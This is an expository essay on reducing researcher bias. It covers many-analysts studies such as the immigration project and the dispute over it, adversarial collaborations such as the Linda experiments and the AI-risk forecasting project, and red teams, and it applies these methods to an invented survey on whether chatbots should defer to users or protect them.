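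All these teams received data that someone else had collected. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (2020), Landy, Jia and colleagues had teams design the studies too. Fifteen teams wrote their own materials to test the same five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. The organisers then randomly assigned these materials to more than 15,000 participants. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The narrowest range of estimates for any hypothesis was −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The teams' skill at designing studies explained almost none of the variation in results.

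In the red-card project, by contrast, no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The two projects addressed different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a team studying values has at least as much reason to worry about who writes the questionnaire as about who analyses the answers. A many-analysts project that starts from a finished survey can't reveal bias in the survey itself.

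### The immigration project

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes the project that bears most directly on prior views. The hypothesis was that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from an international survey that asks whether the government should be responsible for things like health care, housing and pensions.

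Before they started, the researchers said, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed, and whether they expected the hypothesis to be true. Each team of one to three people then reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, and extended it however they saw fit. The organisers coordinated 161 researchers in 73 teams, but the dataset that others have since reanalysed covers 158 of them in 71 teams, who submitted 1,253 estimates.

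Each estimate gives the change in support for government programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. A tenth of the estimates showed support falling by about 7 points or more, and another tenth showed it rising by about 5 points or more. Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. The teams' expertise, beliefs and expectations barely predicted their results.

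Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, not one. They could choose between two measures of immigration and among six policy areas, and there is no reason why immigration should affect support for pensions and unemployment benefits equally. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point still matters for interpreting the spread of results. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review of many-team projects, left this one out because each team had reported various results and it was unclear which to count.

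The same problem would arise if teams measured a demand for "safe" AI in different ways. Each team could be right about what it measured, in which case the difference between their results would be weak evidence of bias.

### How politics could work through the choice of model

Borjas, a Harvard economist, and Breznau, who had led the original project, later returned to the question about immigration laws. According to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, Breznau at first doubted any link between researchers' politics and their results. The two classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member had answered 1 or 2. That gave 31 pro-immigration teams, nine anti-immigration teams and 31 moderate ones.

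Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams' (standard error 0.031), after adjusting for the teams' disciplines, size, statistical skill and experience of the topic. This means that for a one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, pro-immigration teams' estimates of the change in support were 8.5 points higher on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 15 points, so the effect could be small or very large.

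This result is compatible with the original finding that almost all the variation was unexplained. Politics can shift a group's average while individual teams still differ widely for other reasons. Together, the team characteristics in Borjas and Breznau's analysis, including politics, explained only about 7% of the variation.

The original analysis had missed the link, they argue, because it controlled for the statistical models that teams had chosen. A simple example shows how this can hide an effect. Suppose teams choose between model A, which always gives an estimate of +0.05, and model B, which always gives −0.05. Three-quarters of pro-immigration teams choose A, and three-quarters of anti-immigration teams choose B. The pro-immigration teams' average is

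0.75 × 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.05 = +0.025

and the anti-immigration teams' average is −0.025, so the gap is 0.05. But if an analyst compares only teams that used the same model, the gap disappears, because the software returns the same number whatever the user's politics. Politics affected the results by influencing the choice of model, and controlling for that choice removed the effect from view.

Researchers studying values could make the same mistake. If analysts who favour strict limits on AI write different codebooks from analysts who oppose such limits, comparing only teams with similar codebooks would hide most of the difference between the two groups.

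Borjas and Breznau identified five decisions that seemed to matter in combination:

- whether to merge the survey's questions about different programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigrants' share of the population or the yearly flow of migrants
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

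Teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each combination and found that only anti-immigration teams had used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams those with the highest. They concluded that the five decisions accounted for 68% of the gap. Part of that figure may come from the method itself, because when only one team used a combination, the average is that team's own result and matches it perfectly. Leaving each team's result out of the average it is compared with would give a fairer figure.

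None of this requires dishonesty, because, as Borjas and Breznau suggest, researchers have limited time and may stop looking once they find a result that makes an appealing story. An experiment by Ferman and Finamor (2025), *There must be an error here!*, supports part of that explanation. They gave applicants for research jobs a programming task in which a simple mistake led, at random, to either an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected.

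The project also had researchers rate one another's models from a description, without seeing the results. Moderate teams scored highest, at 0.35 standard deviations above the average. Anti-immigration teams scored 0.03 above it, and pro-immigration teams scored 0.33 below. Borjas and Breznau take this as a sign that politics affected the quality of research, but they acknowledge that reviewers may have preferred conventional models. Every team had begun by reproducing the same study, so a model close to that one would have looked normal to everybody, whether or not it was more accurate.

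### The dispute over four teams

*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reproduces these numbers but rejects the conclusion, mainly because of how Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines.

Borjas and Breznau used fixed effects, which give each category of team its own baseline. The analysis therefore compares teams only with others in the same category, such as sociologists with sociologists. This is sensible because a researcher's discipline may influence both her politics and her methods. A left-leaning sociologist and a more conservative economist might get different results only because their disciplines teach statistics differently.

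However, adjusting in this way can create a gap that is not visible in the raw results. Imagine eight teams with these estimates:

| Discipline | Anti-immigration teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | One team at −0.12 | Three teams at −0.04 |
| Political science | Three teams at +0.04 | One team at +0.12 |

Within each discipline, the pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.08 higher than the anti-immigration teams', even though both groups average exactly zero overall. The gap disappears in the overall averages because most of the pro-immigration teams are sociologists, and sociologists get lower estimates whatever their politics. Statisticians call this pattern suppression. The gap may be real, but in this example it depends heavily on the only anti-immigration sociology team and the only pro-immigration political science team.

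A ninth team of pro-immigration economists with an estimate of −0.20 would contradict the idea that pro-immigration teams get higher estimates, and would lower their raw average to −0.04. But if economics has its own category, there is no other team in it for comparison, so the category's baseline absorbs the team's whole result and the adjusted gap stays at 0.08. If an analyst instead puts the economists in the same category as the political scientists, the adjusted gap becomes about −0.02, even though the estimates are the same.

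Auspurg and Brüderl say that something like this happened in the immigration study. Borjas and Breznau categorized teams by the lead author's discipline and the team's mix of disciplines, which left some teams alone in their category. As a result, 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis had no influence on the estimated effect of politics. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured the outcome and weighted the estimates as the 2022 paper had done.

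The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes more of Auspurg and Brüderl's comment. They tried 84 versions of the analysis, and politics had no significant effect in 81. The exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants. Auspurg and Brüderl also argue that suppression is rare and often means that a model is wrong, so researchers who find it should explain it. In their view, Borjas and Breznau had not explained why discipline should hide an effect of politics.

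Borjas and Breznau's *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) shows how much the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams depends on this adjustment. With no controls, the gap is 0.05 (standard error 0.03), which is in the direction they claim but could be due to chance. Adjusting for discipline alone doubles it to 0.10 (standard error 0.04). Their general reason for adjusting is sound, but it doesn't explain why the gap should grow. To explain that, they would need evidence that the disciplines with more pro-immigration researchers use methods that produce lower estimates.

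The supplement also reports a result that supports them. When they classified teams only by the lead author's discipline, which has six categories, the gap was 0.068 with a standard error of 0.028. With so few categories, a team is less likely to be the only one in its category, although a small discipline could still contain a single team.

In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error "simply false" and said that they had seen no new evidence that required a correction. Whether this was an error depends partly on how the word is defined. Their original paper described the categories openly, so it was not a programming slip. In the preprint of *Fragile Evidence*, Auspurg and Brüderl wrote that data from the four teams "were excluded", but their later discussion paper has "effectively excluded".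 The later wording is more accurate, since the 80 estimates were in the dataset but could not affect the result that mattered. Yet a reader who saw "1,253 observations" under a table would not have guessed that some of them had no influence on that result.

Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a threshold of 10% instead of the more common 5%. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions, and 81 failed to find one. The two sets of versions were chosen differently. Borjas and Breznau combined choices they had already made in their own tables, while Auspurg and Brüderl deliberately avoided choices they thought were mistaken. All the versions also use the same 71 teams, so neither total is comparable to a count of independent experiments. Which versions are reasonable matters more than how many there are, and people who already know the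 results are badly placed to judge that.

The statistician Andrew Gelman criticised both sides for relying on significance thresholds. In his post *The new rule in economics*, he pointed out that a table in Borjas and Breznau's reply put a star beside any result with a p-value below 0.20, a cutoff he had never seen used before. He also criticised the use of a star at 0.10, but economists commenting on the post said this is normal in their field. Gelman would prefer researchers to say openly that their data are noisy, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat an effect as zero because it misses a threshold. For example, if a corrected analysis put the gap at 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03, the confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.10, which includes both zero and the 0.085 that Borjas and Breznau reported.

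Auspurg and Brüderl have therefore shown that the evidence for an effect of politics is weak, but not that politics had no effect. A result that can disappear when four more teams are counted isn't reliable. In experiments, reviewers judged the same methods differently depending on the conclusion. This gives some independent reason to suspect that politics matters, but those reviewers were assessing research supposedly done by someone else.

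### Which result would a pro-immigration researcher want?

A reader of *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* raised a different problem in the comments. Borjas and Breznau treat support for social programmes as a sign of social cohesion, so they assume that someone who favours immigration would like to find that it increases this support. The reader replied that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state, so they would welcome the opposite result.

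Most of the researchers were sociologists and political scientists, and probably few were libertarians. But the project asked them only about immigration laws, not which result they hoped for. If pro-immigration teams had produced lower estimates, a critic could have explained that as bias too, by saying the teams wanted to show that immigrants don't increase the cost of welfare. Because bias could explain either result after the fact, the result that occurred is much weaker evidence for it.

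The project asked researchers what they expected, and 55% thought that immigration somewhat reduces support for social policies. Their expectations were almost unrelated to their views on immigration laws (a correlation of −0.08) and did not significantly predict the average size of their estimates. A team that records only its analysts' expectations, or only their political views, could therefore miss a bias caused by the other.

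### How many teams it would take

The immigration project had too few teams with opposing views to show whether prior views predict results. It produced 1,253 estimates, but the comparison depends mainly on the number of teams, because estimates from one team tend to resemble one another and views on immigration vary between researchers and teams, not between a team's models. Only about a dozen of the 158 researchers answered 1 or 2 on the question about immigration laws, and nobody answered 0.

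To have an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs a standard error small enough that

true gap ≥ 2.8 × standard error

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With Borjas and Breznau's standard error of 0.031, the smallest gap that meets this condition is 0.087. The gap they reported, 0.085, is just below it.

If the true gap were 0.03, which is still three percentage points of public support, the project would have had only about a one in six chance of a significant result. Any significant result in the right direction would have had to be at least 1.96 × 0.031, or 0.061, which is twice the true gap. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate it.

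Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of teams, so halving the error takes four times as many teams. The balance between the two sides matters as well. If individual teams' results have a variance of v, the variance of the gap between two groups of n₁ and n₂ teams is

v × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With nine teams on one side and 31 on the other, the sum in brackets is 0.143. Fourteen teams on each side would give the same figure, so 28 evenly split teams are as informative as these 40. The moderate teams help estimate the effects of discipline and skill but add little to the comparison between the two sides.

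The table shows roughly how many teams a study needs for an 80% chance of success, assuming that teams vary as much as they did in the immigration project and that the adjustments for discipline and skill work as well as they did there.

| True gap | Teams needed with the immigration project's mix of views | Teams needed with half on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.085 | 75 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 215 | 85 |
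| 0.03 | 595 | 235 |

In the design for comparing transcripts, eight teams with opposing views can be enough, but only if the two sides' results barely overlap. If prior views shift the results only slightly and the two sides overlap a lot, a project needs dozens or hundreds of teams.

### What analysts believed about religion and wellbeing

Other projects have measured analysts' expectations, but lopsided opinions are a problem there too. The 120 teams in the experiment on blind analysis were studying whether religious people report greater wellbeing. *A many-analysts approach to the relation between religiosity and well-being* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2022) reports that all but three teams found a positive relationship whose interval excluded zero. Their conclusions varied much less than those in the immigration project.

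*Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* reports teams' beliefs on the same question before and after they analysed the data. About 74% of the teams thought the relationship likely beforehand, and 95% did afterwards. Overall, 45% of the teams became more convinced, 10% became less convinced and 45% did not change their minds.

If the data really do show a positive relationship, sensible analysts should respond this way. Analysts who looked less hard for problems once they had the answer they expected might too. To tell these two explanations apart, the organisers would need many teams that expected no relationship or a negative one, but only about a quarter of the teams had not thought a positive relationship likely. Even an equal split between teams that expected a positive relationship and teams that doubted it would show only the effect of expectations. Someone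 can expect religion to improve wellbeing without hoping that it does, and a religious researcher might care about the answer far more than her stated expectation suggests.

### A project on AI survey data

Suppose a developer has survey answers from thousands of people and wants to know whether those who use AI more often want fewer limits on what AI agents may do. The answer could affect policy, because opponents of regulation could say that fear comes from unfamiliarity if frequent users want fewer limits, and supporters could say that experience teaches caution if they want more. An organiser could give the same data to teams that support regulation and teams that oppose it, as in the immigration project, but should change how they recruit the teams and what they decide beforehand.

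The organisers should recruit equal numbers of teams that favour and oppose strict limits, with only people of similar views in each team. They should also balance the two sides within each discipline, so that if there are ten teams of computer scientists, five favour strict limits and five oppose them. The gap between the two sides' average estimates would then be the same with or without adjusting for discipline, and nobody could change it by redrawing the list of disciplines. With forty teams on each side, the project could reliably detect a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations of the teams' estimates. A smaller project could still show how much the teams differ, but its organisers should not promise to explain why.

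Before seeing the data, each analyst should record her own view, the result she predicts and the result she hopes for, as in a single team's study. Borjas and Breznau suspect that some researchers hid anti-immigration views because the organisers would see their answers. Someone outside the project should therefore hold the answers and give the organisers only a code for each team's side.

The organisers can then register a prediction, such as "Teams that favour strict limits will report that frequent users want more limits than the opposing teams report." If the recorded hopes show that the two sides don't in fact want different results, the organisers should choose another question before going any further. They should also register how they will test the prediction:

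- how each team must define "frequent use" and "limits", or which definitions it may choose between
- one main estimate from each team, in a fixed unit
- a main comparison between the two sides that doesn't control for the teams' choice of model
- how much weight each team gets, and how to treat teams that drop out
- a second analysis of which choices explain any gap, with each team left out of the averages used to predict its own result

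Teams should keep an automatic log of every model they run, including those they discard. The immigration project had no such record, so Borjas and Breznau could not tell whether researchers had tried several models and kept the one they liked. They also warn that AI could make it much easier to search for a model that confirms what a researcher already thinks. An analyst can now ask an AI agent to fit hundreds of models in an afternoon, so a log of only the analyst's own work would miss most of the search.

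Even in a balanced project, the organisers can't assign opinions to people at random, so the two camps may still differ in ways that nobody measured. But the organisers can randomise which camp the data seem to support. They could randomly choose half the teams in each camp and reverse the scale for limits in those teams' data, so that people who want strict limits appear to want few. When the results come in, the organisers would convert those teams' estimates back to the original scale.

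Suppose the true relationship is r, and the teams in one camp shift their estimates by b towards the answer they want. Teams with the normal data report r + b. Teams with the reversed data report −r + b, which becomes r − b when the organisers flip the sign. The difference between the two halves is 2b, whatever r is. Because both halves come from the same camp and were assigned their data at random, they should have similar disciplines and skills, so no fixed effects are needed.

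The teams would have to agree in advance to work on data that might have been altered. This might make them more careful, which would make the bias look smaller than usual. Some might also recognise the reversal from a well-known fact, such as which political party wants more regulation, so the organisers should remove or disguise questions that reveal it. The organisers should then give every team the correct data, ask for a final analysis, and use only those final results to tell the developer what the public wants.

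## Designing the study with people who expect a different answer

In the immigration dispute, the critics began work after everyone knew the results, and the two sides then argued about which analyses were reasonable. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect different results settle such arguments before collecting data, by designing one study together and agreeing on what would count as a fair test. Unlike a team that receives finished transcripts, critics who join this early can change the questions that participants answer.

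The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and promoted it as a substitute for the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published a protocol based on their own dispute. They called the method new, but acknowledged in an *Erratum* later that year that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had worked in much the same way in 1988.

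### The procedure

With some refinements from later projects, the protocol comes down to six steps:

1. State the disagreement. Each side rewrites the disputed claim until the other side accepts the wording.
2. Appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust. The arbiter settles disputes about the design, keeps the records and controls the data.
3. Write down predictions. Each side says which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect.
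4. Agree on the materials, the sample and the analysis, and register them.
5. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may propose one more study after seeing the results.
6. Publish together. If the sides still disagree, each writes its own interpretation, at a length fixed beforehand. If one side pulls out, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened.

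### Linda and the bank tellers

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled their picture of each group. They later asked how many women like Linda fitted each description. Most people avoided the error when they estimated both numbers, but it reappeared when separate groups estimated one each.

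Ralph Hertwig suspected that some participants might have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to include every feminist, just as inviting "friends and colleagues" to a party means inviting people who are either. He asked students in Munich to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit each description. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". When he changed the second phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average estimate for it fell to 125.

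Kahneman replied that "who are" gave people a strong hint about the logic. Hertwig then proposed the phrase "and are", as in "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". He predicted it would remove the error, and Kahneman predicted it would not. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Separate groups of American students each read one description and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. The table gives their average answers.

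| Experiment | Other categories to estimate | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, proposed by Kahneman | Five, with a ranking first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction about "and are" held in experiments 1 and 3, and Hertwig's held in experiment 2. Nobody had predicted that pattern. In experiment 1, even "who are" produced the error, although both men had expected it not to.

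Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that other categories on the page make the error more likely by encouraging people to compare, but they disagreed about the cause. Kahneman thought the ambiguity of "and" had been ruled out, because the clearer phrase had done no better in two experiments. Hertwig thought ambiguity explained experiment 2 well. He also pointed out that the extra categories in experiment 3 had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the one for "and are", so a researcher could create the error by choosing what else to put on the page. That comparison is less certain because the two experiments used students from different universities.

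A replication published 20 years later favoured Kahneman on this point. The replication found the error again with Linda and no support for the ambiguity explanation, according to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in a database of replications. But it found no error with a second character, James, and the database lists the overall outcome as mixed.

### Later collaborations

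Psychologists have long disagreed about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, both sides are equally rigid, or people at the extremes are the most rigid. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in favour of each view. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and rejected any that at least one of them considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people revise a belief after reading evidence.

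They then tested 26 pairs of political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that were fair to both sides. In one pair, the first statement was that social liberals score higher on IQ tests than social conservatives, and the second was that fiscal conservatives score higher than fiscal liberals. Participants in the main studies rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read that a university had found evidence for it, and rated it again. A moderator who had not published first-authored work supporting any of the three views ran the analysis.

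Across 6,181 people, the differences were tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported conservatism was associated with a shift about one point smaller, and the same increase in extremism with a shift 1.0 to 1.5 points smaller. The researchers agreed on these numbers but had deliberately set no minimum size for a meaningful effect. People can therefore still disagree about whether the small, consistent difference shows that conservatives are more rigid or is close enough to zero to consider the sides equal.

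A longer project studied working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind. *How do scientific views change* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes several years of joint experiments by laboratories with three rival theories. Participants memorised letters, did arithmetic for ten seconds and then recalled the letters. The researchers first adjusted each task so that every participant got about 80% right when doing only that task. One camp predicted that combining the tasks would not lower performance on either, because separate systems in the brain handle them. The other two predicted that performance on both would fall.

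Doherty, Belletier and colleagues reported in *Dual-task costs in working memory* that recall of the letters got worse but the arithmetic hardly changed, so each camp was half right. A later study of people aged 18 to 81 also produced results that no camp had fully predicted. Cowan and colleagues say that their general views remain "rather entrenched", but that each camp has modified details of its theory to fit data they all trust.

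The largest case is reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of integrated information theory locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain, while supporters of global neuronal workspace theory give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front. Both camps agreed beforehand on predictions, criteria for passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome. Neutral laboratories then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

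The results challenged both theories. The first camp had expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers found no lasting synchrony. The second had expected a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, but this was generally missing. The neutral researchers and the two camps wrote separate interpretations in the paper, leaving readers to judge between them.

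Critics doubt that the experiment tested the central points of the dispute. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls all three predictions peripheral, because predicting a pattern of brain activity from either theory takes many extra assumptions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a different collaboration, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test side issues. Researchers studying values could make the same mistake if they keep only the questions that both sides find comfortable.

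The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that followed up on a forecasting tournament in which experts and generalist forecasters had disagreed sharply. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

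Participants searched for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their forecasts the most. Neither side moved much towards the other, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. The two groups were much closer on whether AI would cause severe harm within a thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. They may have disagreed mostly about timing, but the longer-term question also covered a wider range of harms, including very low wellbeing, so the two sets of forecasts are not directly comparable.

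*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the two sides did converge. They disagreed about when people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted the competing claims from the published debate and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. After the two sides saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the models helped.

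A collaboration can improve a study's design, narrow the claims people make or change what they believe, and these benefits don't always come together.

| Dispute | Design | Claims | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | New wording and a follow-up from each side | Both men accepted limits on their explanations | Little change |
| Political rigidity | One measure kept out of 44 | "Very small" effects, for one kind of rigidity | Not measured |
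| Working memory | Tasks adjusted to each person's ability | No current theory judged adequate | Details changed, general views did not |
| Consciousness | Neutral laboratories and pass marks set in advance | Main challenges to both theories listed | No conversion reported |
| AI risk | Joint search for questions that would shift forecasts | Disagreement narrower over the long term | Little change |
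| Minority faces | AI-drafted experiments, refined by both camps | Effect tied to who is a minority locally | Confidence converged |

### Whether anyone changes their mind

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture on his experience with the method, Kahneman says that "people don't change their minds". He and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, once disagreed about an effect they were studying. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same.

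Kahneman thinks this happens because working backwards from a known result is easier than working forwards from a theory. Before the experiment, a researcher struggles to see how she could reconcile her theory with a contrary result. Afterwards, she knows exactly what she has to explain and needs to adjust the theory only slightly.

The main systematic evidence comes from Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They contacted 87 people involved in 18 collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of them replied. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

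Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better, and serious conflict was rare. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, although nine of those would need the right partner or question. But nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and the respondents were judging their own work. Isch's team also had a stake in the answer. Clark and Tetlock founded a project that helps scientists set up such studies, according to Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*. One member of Isch's team sorted the open answers into categories, and a coder who doubted the method might have read some of the "complicated" answers as no change.

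A small change of mind can also be reasonable. Suppose a researcher is 95% sure of her theory, then sees a result that is four times as likely if her rival's theory is right as if hers is. Her odds fall from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, so she should still be about 83% sure. She could honestly say she hadn't changed her mind. A reader who started at 50% should drop to 20% after the same result.

This supports Kahneman's answer to his own pessimism, that a collaboration can advance a science by persuading other people. He cites research on priming, including a famous study in which people walked more slowly after being made to think about old age. When many of these findings failed to replicate, the researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on the subject. But his example involves failed replications, not adversarial collaborations, and Isch and colleagues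 did not survey readers. A developer could test the idea by giving some staff a joint report and others a report by one side on the same data, then comparing how far each group's opinions moved.

### Who takes part, and what they leave out

Researchers who fear that their theory is weak have good reason to refuse to collaborate with people who disagree with them. Kahneman once invited two critics to work with him, and both declined, one because he thought a controversy would be more interesting. In a study of values, the most committed people on each side may also stay away, leaving the study to two moderates who already agree on most things. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people on the edges of a camp when its leaders decline. The organisers could also ask the leaders to name someone they trust to represent them.

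The method takes time and money. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who disagreed about expert intuition, spent six or seven years on one joint paper. Kahneman put the budget for five collaborations on consciousness at $20 million. A survey about chatbots would cost far less, but the two sides could still easily spend months on the wording.

Agreement can also produce bland conclusions. Cowan and colleagues suspect that any of their groups, working alone, would have written a discussion that favoured its own theory, and they admit that losing such bold arguments may be a drawback. Having each side write its own interpretation helps. A bigger danger in value elicitation is that each side vetoes questions whose answers it expects to contradict its view. The organisers can let a side object to a question's wording but not to its topic.

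Opponents can only correct biases that they don't share. In the rigidity study, every side accepted that people who don't move towards new evidence are being rigid. But the evidence in the first study was little more than a sentence saying that a named university had found something, and a careful reader might reasonably not change her mind because of that. Similarly, two groups of AI researchers who disagree about how protective a chatbot should be may both assume that everyone needs the same rule, or that people know what they would want in a crisis.

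### Red teams

A cheaper option is to hire critics, called a red team, to attack the design before the study runs. They look for leading questions, missing answer options and analyses that favour one conclusion, whereas red teams at AI companies try to make a model misbehave. Lakens's plan to pay critics to check his group's coding applies the same idea at a later stage.

Red-team members don't have to agree on a design or put their names to the result, so people who would never collaborate with the researchers may still take part. They can also come from outside both camps, which makes them more useful for catching biases the camps share. For a study of chatbots, they might include a crisis-line worker, a priest and someone whose request a chatbot has refused.

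But the researchers can ignore a red team's advice, and its members can still reject the findings later. Critics who hope to be hired again may hold back criticism, while those paid for each problem they find may report trivial ones. An independent arbiter could pay only for the problems it judges serious, and the researchers could publish each criticism with their response. None of the collaborations described above tested whether a red team would have improved the design as much as an opponent did, so the choice between the two depends mostly on cost and on how much it matters that opponents accept the result.

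### An example: deference or protection

Isch and colleagues list 17 published adversarial collaborations, none of them about what values AI systems should follow. The project on AI risk comes closest, but it collected forecasts rather than values. The following example is therefore invented.

A deference group believes the public wants chatbots to do what users ask, and a protection group believes the public wants chatbots to keep users from harm. They find that they agree about children and about threats to other people, so they leave those cases out. They also realise that they disagree about what chatbots should do, which a survey can't settle. They agree to ask whether Americans want a chatbot to help when an adult asks for help with something legal, knowing that it could seriously harm them but no one else.

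Each group writes six situations to ask participants about. In one, a man asks a chatbot for a plan to fast for ten days. At first the groups can't agree on whether warning him counts as deference or protection, so they have the chatbot warn him before the question begins. He says he understands and still wants the plan. Participants can answer "give him the plan", "don't give him the plan" or "it depends", with space to explain. The opposing group checks each situation for slanted wording, and a red team reads all 12.

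**Ambiguous answers.** Two coders from each group separately label every "it depends" answer without seeing the totals. An answer counts as deference if the man would get the full plan in the situation described, and as protection if he would not. "Yes, but tell him to see a doctor" is deference. "Only if his doctor approves" is protection, because no doctor has approved. "Just make sure he's okay" is unclear. An answer is labeled unclear unless all four coders agree, and nobody discusses it to reach a consensus.

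**Predictions.** Each group says how likely it thinks each result is.

| Share favouring deference | Deference group's forecast | Protection group's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60% | 70% | 10% |
| 40% to 60% | 25% | 35% |
| Under 40% | 5% | 55% |

To counter Kahneman's 15 points, the arbiter then shows each group invented results that contradict its prediction and asks for an explanation. The protection group says that participants failed to imagine the harm. The deference group says that people want to protect others but would want to decide for themselves. Both explanations can be tested, so the groups add a test of each to the design. For the first, a random half of participants read two possible endings, one good and one bad. For the second, a separately drawn random half answer as if they were the user. With 1,200 people in each half, the margin of error on either difference is about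 four percentage points.

**Stopping rule.** The study ends once 2,400 participants have each answered about one situation. Nobody sees the totals before then, because a group that was ahead would want to stop and one that was behind would want to continue. If the public were evenly split and the groups checked five times for a statistically significant lead, they would find one by chance about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a single check. After the study, each group may propose one follow-up of up to 2,400 people. The project then ends, and the arbiter publishes the results, whatever they are.

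Suppose that 1,248 answers favour deference (52%), 816 favour protection (34%) and 336 are unclear (14%). Depending on what the unclear answers meant, support for deference is between 52% and 66%, or between 50% and 68% after allowing for sampling error. The whole range is clearly above 40%, so the result the protection group thought most likely did not happen. But the range includes values above and below 60%, so the deference group can't claim that its prediction came true.

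The deference group had forecast a 95% chance of a share of at least 40%, and the protection group had forecast a 45% chance. After this result, a reader who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right about the public should give the deference group a probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.45), or about 68%.

The protection group might argue in its separate interpretation that the people who want protection include those most likely to need it. It might then propose a follow-up with people who have been harmed by following a chatbot's advice. The deference group might use its follow-up to show participants full chatbot replies, because it expects refusals to irritate people more when they read them than when they only imagine them.
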